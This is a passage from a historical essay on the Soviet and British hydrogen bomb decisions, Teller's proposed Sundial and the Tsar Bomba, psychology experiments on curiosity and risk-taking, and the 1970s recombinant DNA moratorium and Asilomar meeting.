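Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, dates that programme to June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision. He draws on Soviet documents that Russia began to declassify in 1995. Since 1946 a group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich had been working on the Tube, which was the American Super design that spies had obtained. In April 1948 a detailed report from Fuchs prompted Stalin to push harder. The government then drafted several theorists from a Moscow institute, including Igor Tamm and his former student Andrei Sakharov, to help Zeldovich with his calculations.

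Within two months Sakharov suspected that the Tube would not work and thought of an alternative. In his Layer Cake, shells of fusion fuel and uranium surrounded an atomic bomb, which would compress and heat them. That autumn another physicist, Vitaly Ginzburg, suggested a solid fuel containing lithium, which was much easier to handle than liquid deuterium. The authorities approved the Layer Cake but also continued work on the Tube. The bomb of August 1953 was a Layer Cake. But Soviet physicists calculated that this design could reach about a megaton at most, so a much larger bomb would need a different design.

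American scientists had spent years trying to interest their government in a hydrogen bomb, whereas the Soviet government wanted one and assigned scientists to it. The Soviet crash programme therefore didn't need scientists' curiosity to get started, though curiosity may have affected how well they worked. Sakharov, for example, was ordered to help with another group's calculations, and he went looking for a better bomb.

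### What Sakharov said about his motives

Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In his memoirs, written mostly in the 1980s, he recalled that nobody had asked whether he wanted to join the project, but that the energy he put into it was his own. He called the physics of nuclear explosions a "theoretician's paradise". He also defended Fermi's reputed remark about superb physics, which he thought was sincere.

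But he said that the physics was not his main reason. He believed the work was essential because the world would be safer if the Soviet Union could match American weapons. Gorelik quotes him as saying that at the time he thought he and Stalin shared the goal of "building up the nation's strength to ensure peace after a devastating war". Sakharov later concluded that he had been "creating an illusory world to justify myself".

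Sakharov's admission that he had once believed in Stalin's aims is credible, because a dissident had little to gain by making it. His last remark, however, makes his motives harder to rank. If he needed to believe in parity to justify himself, the belief may partly have been a way of feeling better about work he was ordered to do and also enjoyed. Oppenheimer's and Teller's motives present the same difficulty, but Sakharov is unusual in having pointed it out himself.

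### Whether the Soviet bomb depended on American work

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a good idea along with a bad design, but it used the bad design. American theorists had largely given up on the Super by the end of 1950, while Soviet theorists did not abandon the Tube until the end of 1953, so espionage probably led them to waste a good deal of effort.

The same 1948 report also contained a good idea, Fuchs's 1946 scheme for compressing fusion fuel with radiation. Zeldovich did not see its potential. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, the programme's scientific head, asked permission to show the intelligence material to Tamm. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the programme for Stalin, refused because he wanted to limit the number of people who knew about it. By then Sakharov had proposed exploding a separate plutonium charge to compress the Layer Cake before it went off, about two years before Ulam suggested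 something similar at Los Alamos. Gorelik thinks that Sakharov would have understood Fuchs's idea better than Teller did, and that Beria's refusal was lucky for humanity. This is speculation, but by 1949 the Soviets do seem to have had both halves of the 1951 design, held by people who were not allowed to discuss them with each other.

Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues worked out radiation implosion in the spring of 1954. The historian Alex Wellerstein, drawing on many Russian memoirs and official histories, thinks they did so on their own, though some details are still unclear (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Fallout from Mike could have helped them, since it contained evidence of how strongly the Americans had compressed their fuel, but Khariton later said that Soviet fallout research was too poorly organised at the time to produce useful results. Soviet physicists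 knew, however, that the Americans had set off a 10-megaton explosion, which their own Layer Cake could not match, and this must have encouraged them to look for a better design.

The Soviet Union took the idea of the Super from American work but developed a working bomb independently. This supports the claim that curious scientists keep an idea available until a sponsor wants it, though awkwardly, because the sponsor can be a rival government. Teller's group worked on the Super up to 1946, when few people in Washington were asking for it, and that work also reached Stalin, who ordered a crash programme before Truman did.

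### York's alternative histories

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York examined whether the United States had to build the bomb if the Soviet Union was going to build it anyway. York had worked on weapons at Livermore, the California laboratory set up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. He asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice in 1950.

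York assumed that the United States would have given up the Super but worked harder on atomic bombs and the booster, as the committee wanted. In the best case, nobody would have found the new design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York thought they were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been, and might have kept the hydrogen bomb from spreading or even from appearing. He thought this much less likely than not, but worth a small risk.

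He then considered two less favourable cases, in both of which the Soviet Union ignored America's restraint. It would have tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it really did. By then the United States would have had King, a bomb at least as powerful, so the Soviets would have caught up without going ahead. American instruments would have shown that the Soviet bomb was partly thermonuclear, and Washington would have begun a crash programme with much broader support than the real one had in 1950.

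If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested Mike in about April 1956. York thought the device might have been ready as early as September 1955, because by 1953 the country would have had results from the booster, several more years of theory and much better computers.

The two cases differ only in when the Soviets would have reached a true hydrogen bomb. York thought it most likely that they would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without Mike they could not have studied its fallout or known that a much better design existed. In the worst plausible case, they would have reached it on the same date as they actually did.

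| | First American test of a multi-megaton bomb | First Soviet test of a true hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

By this estimate, the United States would have had its bomb about three years later than it did. It would still have been first in the probable case, and between two months ahead and five months behind in the worst case. York did not think such a gap mattered, because a country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and America could produce them faster. In the meantime, its many atomic bombs, including some as powerful as King, would have been enough to deter an attack.

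### Objections to York

Sakharov made the best-known objection. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do and would never have given it up, and that they would have taken any American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity to be exploited at once. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and his view counts heavily against the committee's hope that America could set an example. It is a much weaker objection to York's argument, because York assumed in both of his main cases that the Soviets would go ahead. York's hopeful case also depended on Khrushchev, who came to power only after Stalin's death in 1953.

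York was also wrong about when the Soviet effort began. He thought that both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. The error doesn't affect his worst case, which uses the real date of the Soviet test, but it makes his probable case less certain. The Soviets had begun in 1948 and had already thought of compressing the fuel with a second bomb, so they may have needed less help from Mike than York supposed. If Beria had let Tamm's group read Fuchs's report, they might even have tested a true hydrogen bomb some years before 1955, which is earlier than in York's worst case.

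York measured the loss in military terms, by what each side could destroy. Truman's advisers were at least as worried about how frightened Americans and their allies would be if only the Soviet Union had such a weapon. Even a five-month Soviet monopoly might have had serious political effects, which York's dates don't measure. No one in 1950 could have done his calculation either, because it relies on knowing how the Soviet tests turned out.

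York still seems roughly right that the United States could probably have waited until 1953 without disaster, though with more risk than he allowed. The advocates were correct that the Soviet Union would build the bomb, but the evidence that America had to build it first is much weaker.

### The British decision

In December 1953 Winston Churchill told Eisenhower that Britain did not intend to develop hydrogen bombs. The Royal Air Force had calculated that atomic bombs, which Britain had first tested the year before, would be enough for most targets. Seven months later his cabinet decided to build hydrogen bombs.

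In between, American tests in March 1954 showed that a hydrogen bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. William Penney, who led the design of British bombs, briefed the military chiefs and senior officials that month, and the chiefs then recommended a British hydrogen bomb. On 1 June a committee of senior ministers under Churchill concluded that "we must maintain and strengthen our position as a world power". The First Sea Lord, Rhoderick McGrigor, said that Britain needed the bomb to claim membership of the "Allied H-Club". Ministers also hoped that it would persuade the Americans to share nuclear information again, which Congress had stopped in 1946. When Churchill told the full cabinet on 7 July, several members were annoyed that he had not consulted them, and the cabinet did not agree until 27 July.

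The Americans had already shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so curiosity about that question cannot explain this decision. British scientists did not yet know how to make one. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, reported that "we think we know how", but Penney was less confident, and his staff later tried three kinds of design. Some of them no doubt found the problem interesting. But no group of British physicists had spent years pressing for the bomb, as Teller had, and Penney had trouble finding enough skilled people to work on it.

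Calls for caution may even have hurried the British. After fallout from the March tests injured the Japanese fishermen, trade unions and the Labour Party called for a moratorium on nuclear tests, and the American government showed some interest. British officials saw that a moratorium before they had tested a hydrogen bomb would leave Britain permanently inferior. As pressure for a moratorium grew, they set a deadline of 1 April 1957 for the first test.

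The British work shows that York was right that fallout from one country's test could help another, even if the Soviets had made poor use of Mike. Debris from the Soviet test of November 1955 contained uranium-233, a rare isotope that Soviet scientists had used to tell what happened in different parts of the bomb. The British worked out from this that the bomb had two separate stages, and within about five months they had their own two-stage design.

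Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The following year the United States agreed to share nuclear information with Britain again, which gave the British government much of what it had wanted from the bomb.

### Sundial

In July 1954, while the British cabinet was deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the General Advisory Committee, now chaired by Rabi, met in New Mexico to hear from the American weapons laboratories. On 14 July Bradbury complained that the country had been designing weapons without knowing what it needed them for, because it wanted "to be able to do anything". He thought that existing hydrogen bombs already covered the large end of the range and that the laboratories should concentrate on smaller weapons.

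That afternoon Teller spoke for Livermore. He supported small weapons too, but he also raised "the possibility of much bigger bangs". Livermore was working on two designs, according to Wellerstein. Gnomon, with a yield of 1,000 megatons, would trigger Sundial, with a yield of 10,000 megatons. Sundial would have extended the chain of explosions in the 1951 design.

At 10,000 megatons, Sundial would have been about 670 times as powerful as the largest bomb the United States ever tested. Scaling up the damage from smaller bombs would not predict its effects, because an explosion of this size would blow a hole in the atmosphere. A 1963 study estimated that a bomb this powerful exploding 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, roughly the size of France. Sundial would also have been far too heavy for any aircraft to lift. In 1961 American officials thought a 100-megaton bomb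 would weigh about 30,000 pounds. A bomb's weight grows roughly in proportion to its energy, so at that rate Sundial would have weighed about 3 million pounds.

The committee discussed the idea after Teller had gone. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the minutes, which record that one member, Whitman, had been shocked by the thought of such a bomb because "it would contaminate the earth". Another, Fisk, wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it. Rabi called it an advertising stunt and said that nobody should take it too seriously. An estimate that the chemist Willard Libby gave at the same meeting supported Whitman's concern. Libby said that radioactive contamination might become dangerous somewhere between 2,000 and 20,000 megatons, and a single Sundial would have been well inside that range.

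The committee's formal letter was milder. The General Advisory Committee (1954) told Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, that it felt "a certain concern" about Livermore's programme as a whole, and suggested giving the laboratory a full-time director. It also backed Bradbury's view that designers should start from a weapon's intended mission. The released text does not mention Sundial, though censors have cut some passages.

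### Why Teller proposed it

Rabi may have been wrong to think that Teller was bluffing. A scientist who had worked with Teller told Wellerstein that Teller was surely serious, "until the next enthusiasm took over". Teller had long been thinking about such weapons. Robert Serber remembered a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard in Teller's wartime office. Teller gave the delivery method for the largest as "Backyard", since it would probably kill everyone on earth wherever it went off.

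Wellerstein attributes the proposal to ambition more than to a belief that it would make America safer. That is plausible, but Livermore's position was probably also part of the reason. The only hydrogen bomb it had tested that spring had failed, and the Commission had cancelled another that used the same principle. Von Neumann, who was on the committee, said the laboratory's objectives seemed to amount to doing something riskier than Los Alamos, which left it without a real programme of its own. A laboratory in that position has good reason to propose something spectacular. Curiosity may also have played a part, but the record of Teller's talk is still mostly secret, and nothing public shows him asking a scientific question that Sundial would have answered.

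Livermore remained enthusiastic despite the committee's scorn. By March 1955 it had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon, and it planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956. A memorandum from December 1955 discusses whether a projected 60-megaton test might cause a tsunami. The test never took place. The exact reason is unclear because the government has blacked out almost every word of the Gnomon reports it has released. But there is no sign that anyone with the power to order Sundial ever wanted it. At the July meeting von Neumann had reported that the air force was very interested in large weapons, but that its existing ones could essentially meet its needs.

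### A giant bomb that did have a sponsor

The Soviet government did want a giant bomb. Late in 1955 Avraamiy Zavenyagin, the minister in charge of the nuclear programme, proposed scaling up the new hydrogen bomb to 20 or 30 megatons. Technicians had it ready by the autumn of 1956, but officials postponed the test because the scientists could not predict how far the blast and fallout would travel. Zavenyagin died on the last day of the year, and the project seems to have ended with his death. By 1958 the government had ordered the bomb's parts recycled, apart from the enormous casing.

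Weapons designers revived the idea of a very large bomb. According to their later accounts, foreign press reports about gigaton bombs in May 1960 led Sakharov and others to work out at once whether such bombs were plausible. They planned a fairly small experiment until they came across the old casing, whose size inspired them to try for a full-sized bomb. They seem to have been acting out of curiosity, before anyone had asked for such a weapon. At a meeting in July 1961, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that he meant to resume testing, and apparently asked for proposals. Someone suggested 100 megatons, and Khrushchev, who was in the middle of a crisis over Berlin and wanted to look tough, accepted. On 30 October, 16 weeks after the meeting, a bomber dropped the result, later called the Tsar Bomba, over an Arctic island.

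Sakharov had told Khrushchev at that meeting that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev had angrily told him to stay out of politics. Sakharov then managed the project. In 1958 he had calculated that each megaton exploded in the air, even by a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years by producing radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. He had the bomb's outer uranium replaced with lead, which halved its power to 50 megatons and removed most of its fallout. By his own figures it would still cause about 330,000 deaths. He hoped the test would set such an absolute record that it would be the last, but the Soviet Union kept testing in the atmosphere for another year.

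Much the same thing attracted Teller and the Soviet designers. The main difference was that Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West, and a 100-megaton bomb could do that even if it made little sense in a war.

### Whether uselessness or caution stopped Sundial

A sceptic could argue that Sundial is weak evidence of restraint, because the military had no use for it. Wellerstein takes roughly this view of giant bombs in general, arguing that the superpowers gave them up because they were hard to use, not because their power was shocking. In 1960 the American stockpile totalled about 20,000 megatons, equivalent to two Sundials, spread across smaller weapons that were easier to use.

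The arithmetic supports his view. By the two-thirds rule, a 100-megaton bomb destroys about 4.6 times the area that a 10-megaton bomb does, but weighs about ten times as much.

The official reviews also showed little moral concern. In 1957 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, asked Eisenhower whether this was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower ordered a study, which advised against the bomb, mostly because of the bad publicity, but found that it raised no moral questions beyond those raised by other weapons of mass destruction. The air force looked at yields of up to 1,000 megatons, and its staff concluded in 1959 that such a bomb might be feasible but was not desirable. They thought that lethal fallout might spread beyond the enemy's borders and that the bomb might be impractical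 even to test.

The sceptic is mostly right about Sundial, though the air force's reasons show that danger and uselessness are hard to separate, since a bomb that poisons one's allies is useless because it is dangerous. Whichever reason mattered more, Teller's enthusiasm was not enough to produce the bomb. But Sundial is poor evidence that caution would stop a dangerous technology with an obvious use.

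The events of 1963 are better evidence for caution, because by then the Pentagon wanted a very large bomb. The Tsar Bomba had revived American interest. In 1962 a scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory joked that the Soviet test had made people think there must be a good use for such bombs "that has escaped our attention". In March 1963 the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. The United States was also negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It could not have both the bomb and the treaty, because nobody can contain a 50-megaton explosion underground, where the fireball alone would be about six miles across. As Wellerstein explains in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), the government chose the treaty. McNamara then told Congress that the United States had no great interest in very large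 bombs.

The United States kept the option of testing such a bomb in case the Soviets broke the treaty. Sandia built two giant bomb casings so that the country could quickly test a device of 50 to 100 megatons, and crews practised with them for about a decade. In 1976 the laboratory gave the special transporter for one of the casings to NASA, which used it to load test parachutes for the Space Shuttle.

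## Experiments on curiosity and risk

The weapons scientists in this history who were curious about their work all had other reasons to continue it, such as fear of a rival, orders from superiors or a career. Psychologists can partly separate curiosity from such motives by offering people information they have no use for and attaching a small penalty to it. Several groups have used electric shocks as the penalty. Economists have measured how much pay scientists will give up for the freedom to pursue and publish research.

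### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

Much of this work builds on the economist George Loewenstein's theory that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation people have when they notice a gap in what they know (*The psychology of curiosity*, 1994). In this account, curiosity is rather like hunger, an unpleasant state that the missing information relieves. People can't be curious about a question that has never occurred to them. Fermi's remark to Teller about heating deuterium with an atomic bomb shows how a gap can open.

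Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer tends to disappoint them. Curiosity this intense and impulsive might well override caution. But because it passes quickly, it does not easily explain why Teller worked on the hydrogen bomb for ten years, unless each answer exposed a new gap in his knowledge.

Psychologists still disagree about whether curiosity is unpleasant. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (2021) reports lottery experiments in which one group rated how curious they were about the outcome and another rated how happy they were that the lottery would take place. Greater uncertainty made people more curious but less happy, which fits Loewenstein's account. Noordewier (2020) reviewed recent research and concluded that curious people want both to end their ignorance and to discover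 something new, and that how curiosity feels depends on which desire is stronger. Serber, who remembered the Berkeley conference of 1942 as fun, seems to have felt mostly the pleasure of discovery.

### The shock pens

The best-known experiments appeared in *The Pandora Effect* (2016), by Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago and Bowen Ruan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the first, while 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study, the researchers showed them ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, and said they could click them to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which would not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries and would give a shock.

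In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students were given pens to click, some of which gave an electric shock. Students whose pens were all marked yellow, so that they couldn't tell which would shock them, clicked about five on average. Students who knew what each pen did clicked about three, one green pen that was harmless and two red pens that gave a shock.

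Uncertainty therefore led students to click more pens, but it may not have caused them much extra pain. If half the yellow pens had batteries, five clicks would have produced two or three shocks, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were which. Oddly, those students clicked more red pens than green ones. Uncertainty about which pens worked can't explain that. They may have wanted to know what a shock felt like, or been so bored that they welcomed even a shock.

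In a second study, each student saw ten pens of each colour, and the students clicked more yellow pens than red or green ones. The shocks were about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016).

The third study replaced the pens with 48 buttons on a screen. Some buttons were labelled as playing fingernails on a chalkboard and some as playing running water, while those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. People who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for people who saw mostly labelled ones. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards, so satisfying their curiosity apparently did not make up for the noise.

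Boredom could also explain the pen results, since the students were passing the time. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) distinguishes the two by what people are looking for. A bored person seeks almost any new information, whereas a curious person wants a specific piece of information they lack. A student might have clicked a yellow pen for either reason.

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), another group of researchers left people alone with their thoughts and a device that could shock them at four settings. People showed no clear preference for shocks of random strength, contrary to what Hsee and Ruan's results would suggest. But most tried all four settings, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand. This is fairly good evidence that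 some people wanted to know what the shocks felt like. A few gave themselves hundreds of shocks, perhaps to test their own limits.

In the lottery experiments of *Curiosity or savouring?* (2021), people were more curious about possible gains than about possible losses. In two of the first three experiments, though, uncertainty increased their curiosity about losses roughly as much as it did their curiosity about gains.

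### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (2020), Lau, Ozono and colleagues gave people something specific to be curious about, which makes boredom a less likely explanation. Participants watched short silent videos of professional magicians and rated how much they wanted to know the secret of each trick, from 1 to 7. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six, and they could accept or decline. Winning earned a token that might let them see the secret afterwards, while losing earned one that might lengthen an electric shock at the end of the session. In other rounds, participants could gamble for food on the same terms, having eaten nothing for at least two hours before the experiment.

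The 32 participants in the first experiment declined more often as the risk rose, so they wanted to avoid the shock. But at any level of risk, they were more likely to accept when they were more curious. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra unit of rated curiosity about a trick multiplied the odds of accepting by a little over three, and appetite for a food had almost the same effect.

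In a second experiment, Lau and colleagues tested whether curious people simply underestimated the danger. They asked 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before deciding. The estimates followed the odds on the wheel, and curiosity had no detectable effect on them. A comparison of two statistical models favoured the one without such an effect by about 180 to 1. The participants apparently understood the risk and accepted more of it when they were curious.

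Curiosity can therefore affect what people do about a danger even when they see the danger clearly. Bradbury, for example, called the facts about the hydrogen bomb terrifying in 1945 but still thought someone would have to learn them. However, a wheel that displays the odds leaves little room for wishful thinking, whereas nobody could look up the odds for the Super. At the 1946 conference, enthusiasm did affect the physicists' judgement of whether it would work.

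Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, 31 with magic tricks and 30 with trivia questions. The researchers focused mainly on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. Part of the lower striatum was more active when people saw a trick, question or food they then gambled for. At the moment of decision, part of the upper striatum was more active when they accepted a gamble than when they declined one. The pattern was similar for curiosity and food.

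Lau and colleagues interpret this as evidence that curiosity works by "wanting", a strong urge towards a reward that can overcome the fear of a bad outcome. This differs from Loewenstein's view that people are escaping discomfort, but the researchers could not rule his view out because they did not ask participants how their curiosity felt. They were also cautious about the brain evidence, because the striatum does more than process rewards. Their analysis linking curiosity to the decision through brain activity was correlational and only just reached statistical significance. In a separate scanning study, Martinelli found that people gambled more when they expected to learn the outcome, and that activity in the lower striatum reflected this.

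The researchers set the threatened shock at a level each participant found uncomfortable but not painful, and they never delivered it. In the later experiments, 89 per cent of participants rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5, so most took the threat fairly seriously, though some may have been only half convinced.

### Foreseeing the consequences

Hsee and Ruan's last experiment tested whether forethought would weaken the effect. Online participants saw obscured pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and silverfish, and could click to reveal each insect. As before, they clicked more and felt worse when they did not know what they would see. But when the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked less and felt happier, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

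The General Advisory Committee's meeting of October 1949 is a loose historical parallel, since a weekend of discussion there changed Fermi's mind about the Super. But Fermi was considering the deaths of civilians rather than his own disgust, and Conant was there to argue with him. Thinking ahead also did not deter Bradbury.

People may also avoid thinking about consequences unless someone asks them to. *The demand for and avoidance of information*, which builds on Loewenstein's theory, argues that people seek information about questions they enjoy thinking about and avoid information about those they don't. This avoidance can be harmful. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (2023) notes that many people already receiving medical care pass up free HIV tests each year. Similarly, a physicist might be eager to learn whether a bomb would ignite but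 reluctant to think about whom it would kill. Rotblat's colleagues, who put off the moral debate until after the first test, behaved much as this theory predicts, though some gave other reasons for staying.

### What scientists give up to do research

The participants in these experiments were mostly not scientists, and little depended on their choices. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied a more serious decision, the choice of a job, to see whether scientists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. Comparing salaries between scientists could be misleading, because the best researchers may get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore used data on postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received.

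Job offers with more scientific freedom tended to come with lower pay, even when academic jobs were excluded. This pattern appeared only when comparing offers made to the same person. It suggests that scientists value this freedom enough to accept lower pay for it. A firm may also let its scientists publish for its own benefit, since publishing can give it earlier access to other people's discoveries.

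Later work found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Students who believed they were very able, or who had trained at leading institutions, wanted more money to give it up.

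Scientists' reasons for wanting to publish also varied. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need in jobs that differed in how freely they could publish. Some wanted to advance science, but publishing also helped people find jobs or get funding, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden.

These studies therefore measure curiosity mixed with other motives. A person can be intensely curious and content to keep the answer secret. A strong wish to publish would have drawn scientists away from a secret weapons laboratory, and Bethe named the free exchange of ideas as one reason his colleagues left Los Alamos in 1946. Janger and Nowotny (2013), in *Career choices in academia*, came closer to measuring curiosity itself. They asked academics to choose between hypothetical jobs, and established researchers favoured those with appropriate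 salaries, good colleagues and the freedom to take up new lines of research easily.

Differences between scientists matter because scientists choose where to work. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities. The industry group cared more about salary and access to resources, and was more interested in the later stages of development. A sponsor needs only enough capable people who will accept its terms, even if they are not typical scientists or the most curious ones. Wheeler failed to recruit Feynman to work on the hydrogen bomb, but the project succeeded without him.

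Measuring curiosity through pay is even harder in AI. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1 per cent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. The highest pay is concentrated in large firms with a lot of computing power, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

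Stern could detect a taste for research because jobs that gave scientists more freedom paid less. Some AI firms offer both high pay and computers that no university can provide, so a researcher's decision to join one does not show which of the two they wanted.

### From a pen to a weapons programme

Hsee has suggested that his findings might apply to weapons of mass destruction. He told Chicago Booth Review that the obvious reason for developing them was to gain some benefit, such as security, but asked whether people might also do so "just in order to satisfy our curiosity", without enough attention to the risks. The experiments make it more plausible that curiosity can weaken people's caution, but they can't show that it was strong enough to do so at Los Alamos, where the risks were far greater than a brief shock.

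The students who clicked the pens received the shocks themselves, but the people most at risk from a hydrogen bomb had no part in designing it. A curious scientist might be bolder when the harm would fall on others, or more careful because harming others is worse than harming oneself. The pen and magic-trick experiments did not test either possibility.

The students also acted alone, without needing money or permission. A weapons scientist needs both, and works among colleagues who may restrain or encourage him. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* (2025) links curiosity to risk-taking in traffic partly through conformity, so the people around a curious person may matter a good deal. But traffic is very different from a government laboratory, where officials can cancel a project however curious its staff are.

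The difference in time may matter less than it seems. Building a hydrogen bomb took years, so everyone had many chances to reconsider, and a brief impulse could hardly have lasted that long. But those years also included many small decisions, such as whether to run another calculation or measure another reaction. Each could satisfy some curiosity at little apparent risk, as clicking a pen could. Ulam thought it harmless to calculate whether a terrible weapon was possible, and he never had to make a single decision to invent one.

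## Two pauses in biology, recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have sometimes stopped work they found exciting because they thought it might be dangerous. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Fifty years later, scientists who had hoped to build mirror life, meaning cells made of mirror-image molecules, said nobody should build it. Both groups called for a halt before the work had hurt anyone.

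### Mertz's abandoned experiment

A bacterium given foreign genes can copy them each time it divides and may also make the proteins they code for. Biologists can use this to study a single gene or to make a drug such as insulin. In the early 1970s they mostly used *Escherichia coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread beyond the laboratory.

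*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. She wanted to understand how the virus causes tumours, which might help cancer research. In the summer of 1971 she told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that her group was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified that she might put a cancer-causing gene into a gut bacterium, and contacted Berg to insist that the work stop.

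Mertz had not seriously considered this risk, but she already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she told Berg she would not continue. Berg saw no real danger at first. He agreed to wait because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Their restraint did not delay the field for long. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to put frog DNA into bacteria. They chose a gene that all organisms have, so the experiment looked less risky than Mertz's. Cohen, Boyer and others had also made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. That summer, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the dangers, and the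 Academy turned to Berg.

### The 1974 letter

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published an open letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They advised caution, but not a halt, in adding animal DNA to bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to consider drawing up safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

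The signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments, a real sacrifice for people who wanted the results. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Unlike the physicists, who wanted to keep their results from a rival, the biologists were asking one another not to do the experiments.

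According to the National Library of Medicine, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. It covered only two kinds of experiment, and the meeting that decided how to resume took place just seven months after the letter. Berg's group wanted only a delay, whereas the General Advisory Committee had hoped in 1949 that nobody would ever develop the Super.

### The Asilomar meeting

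In February 1975, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Alex Capron, who attended, remembers scientists queuing for a payphone during the breaks to tell colleagues about advances they had just heard of. He says the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but most of the scientists were thinking about "how exciting it will be to do the work" (Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025)). His memory is fifty years old, but it fits the participants' decision, which was not unanimous, to let the research go ahead under strict rules.

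They also had a selfish reason to be careful. The lawyers warned them that less sympathetic people would step in if they did not take the lead. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later admission that the scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, likewise thinks that they accepted rules of their own making because they expected federal rules to be harsher. Watson, who had signed the letter, now heckled that nobody could measure the risks. He wanted to get on with the experiments. Most of the others did too, but they thought that rules were the surest way to get permission.

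The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. They set stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, using two scales. The first scale covered the laboratory. P1, the lowest level, required only standard practice. P2 added a few precautions, and P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out, as for work with the most dangerous known germs.

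The second scale covered the bacteria themselves, as a safeguard in case the laboratory's precautions failed. For EK1, researchers used a standard strain that was unlikely to settle in the human gut. For EK2, they needed a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, animal feeding tests also had to confirm that the strain was safe.

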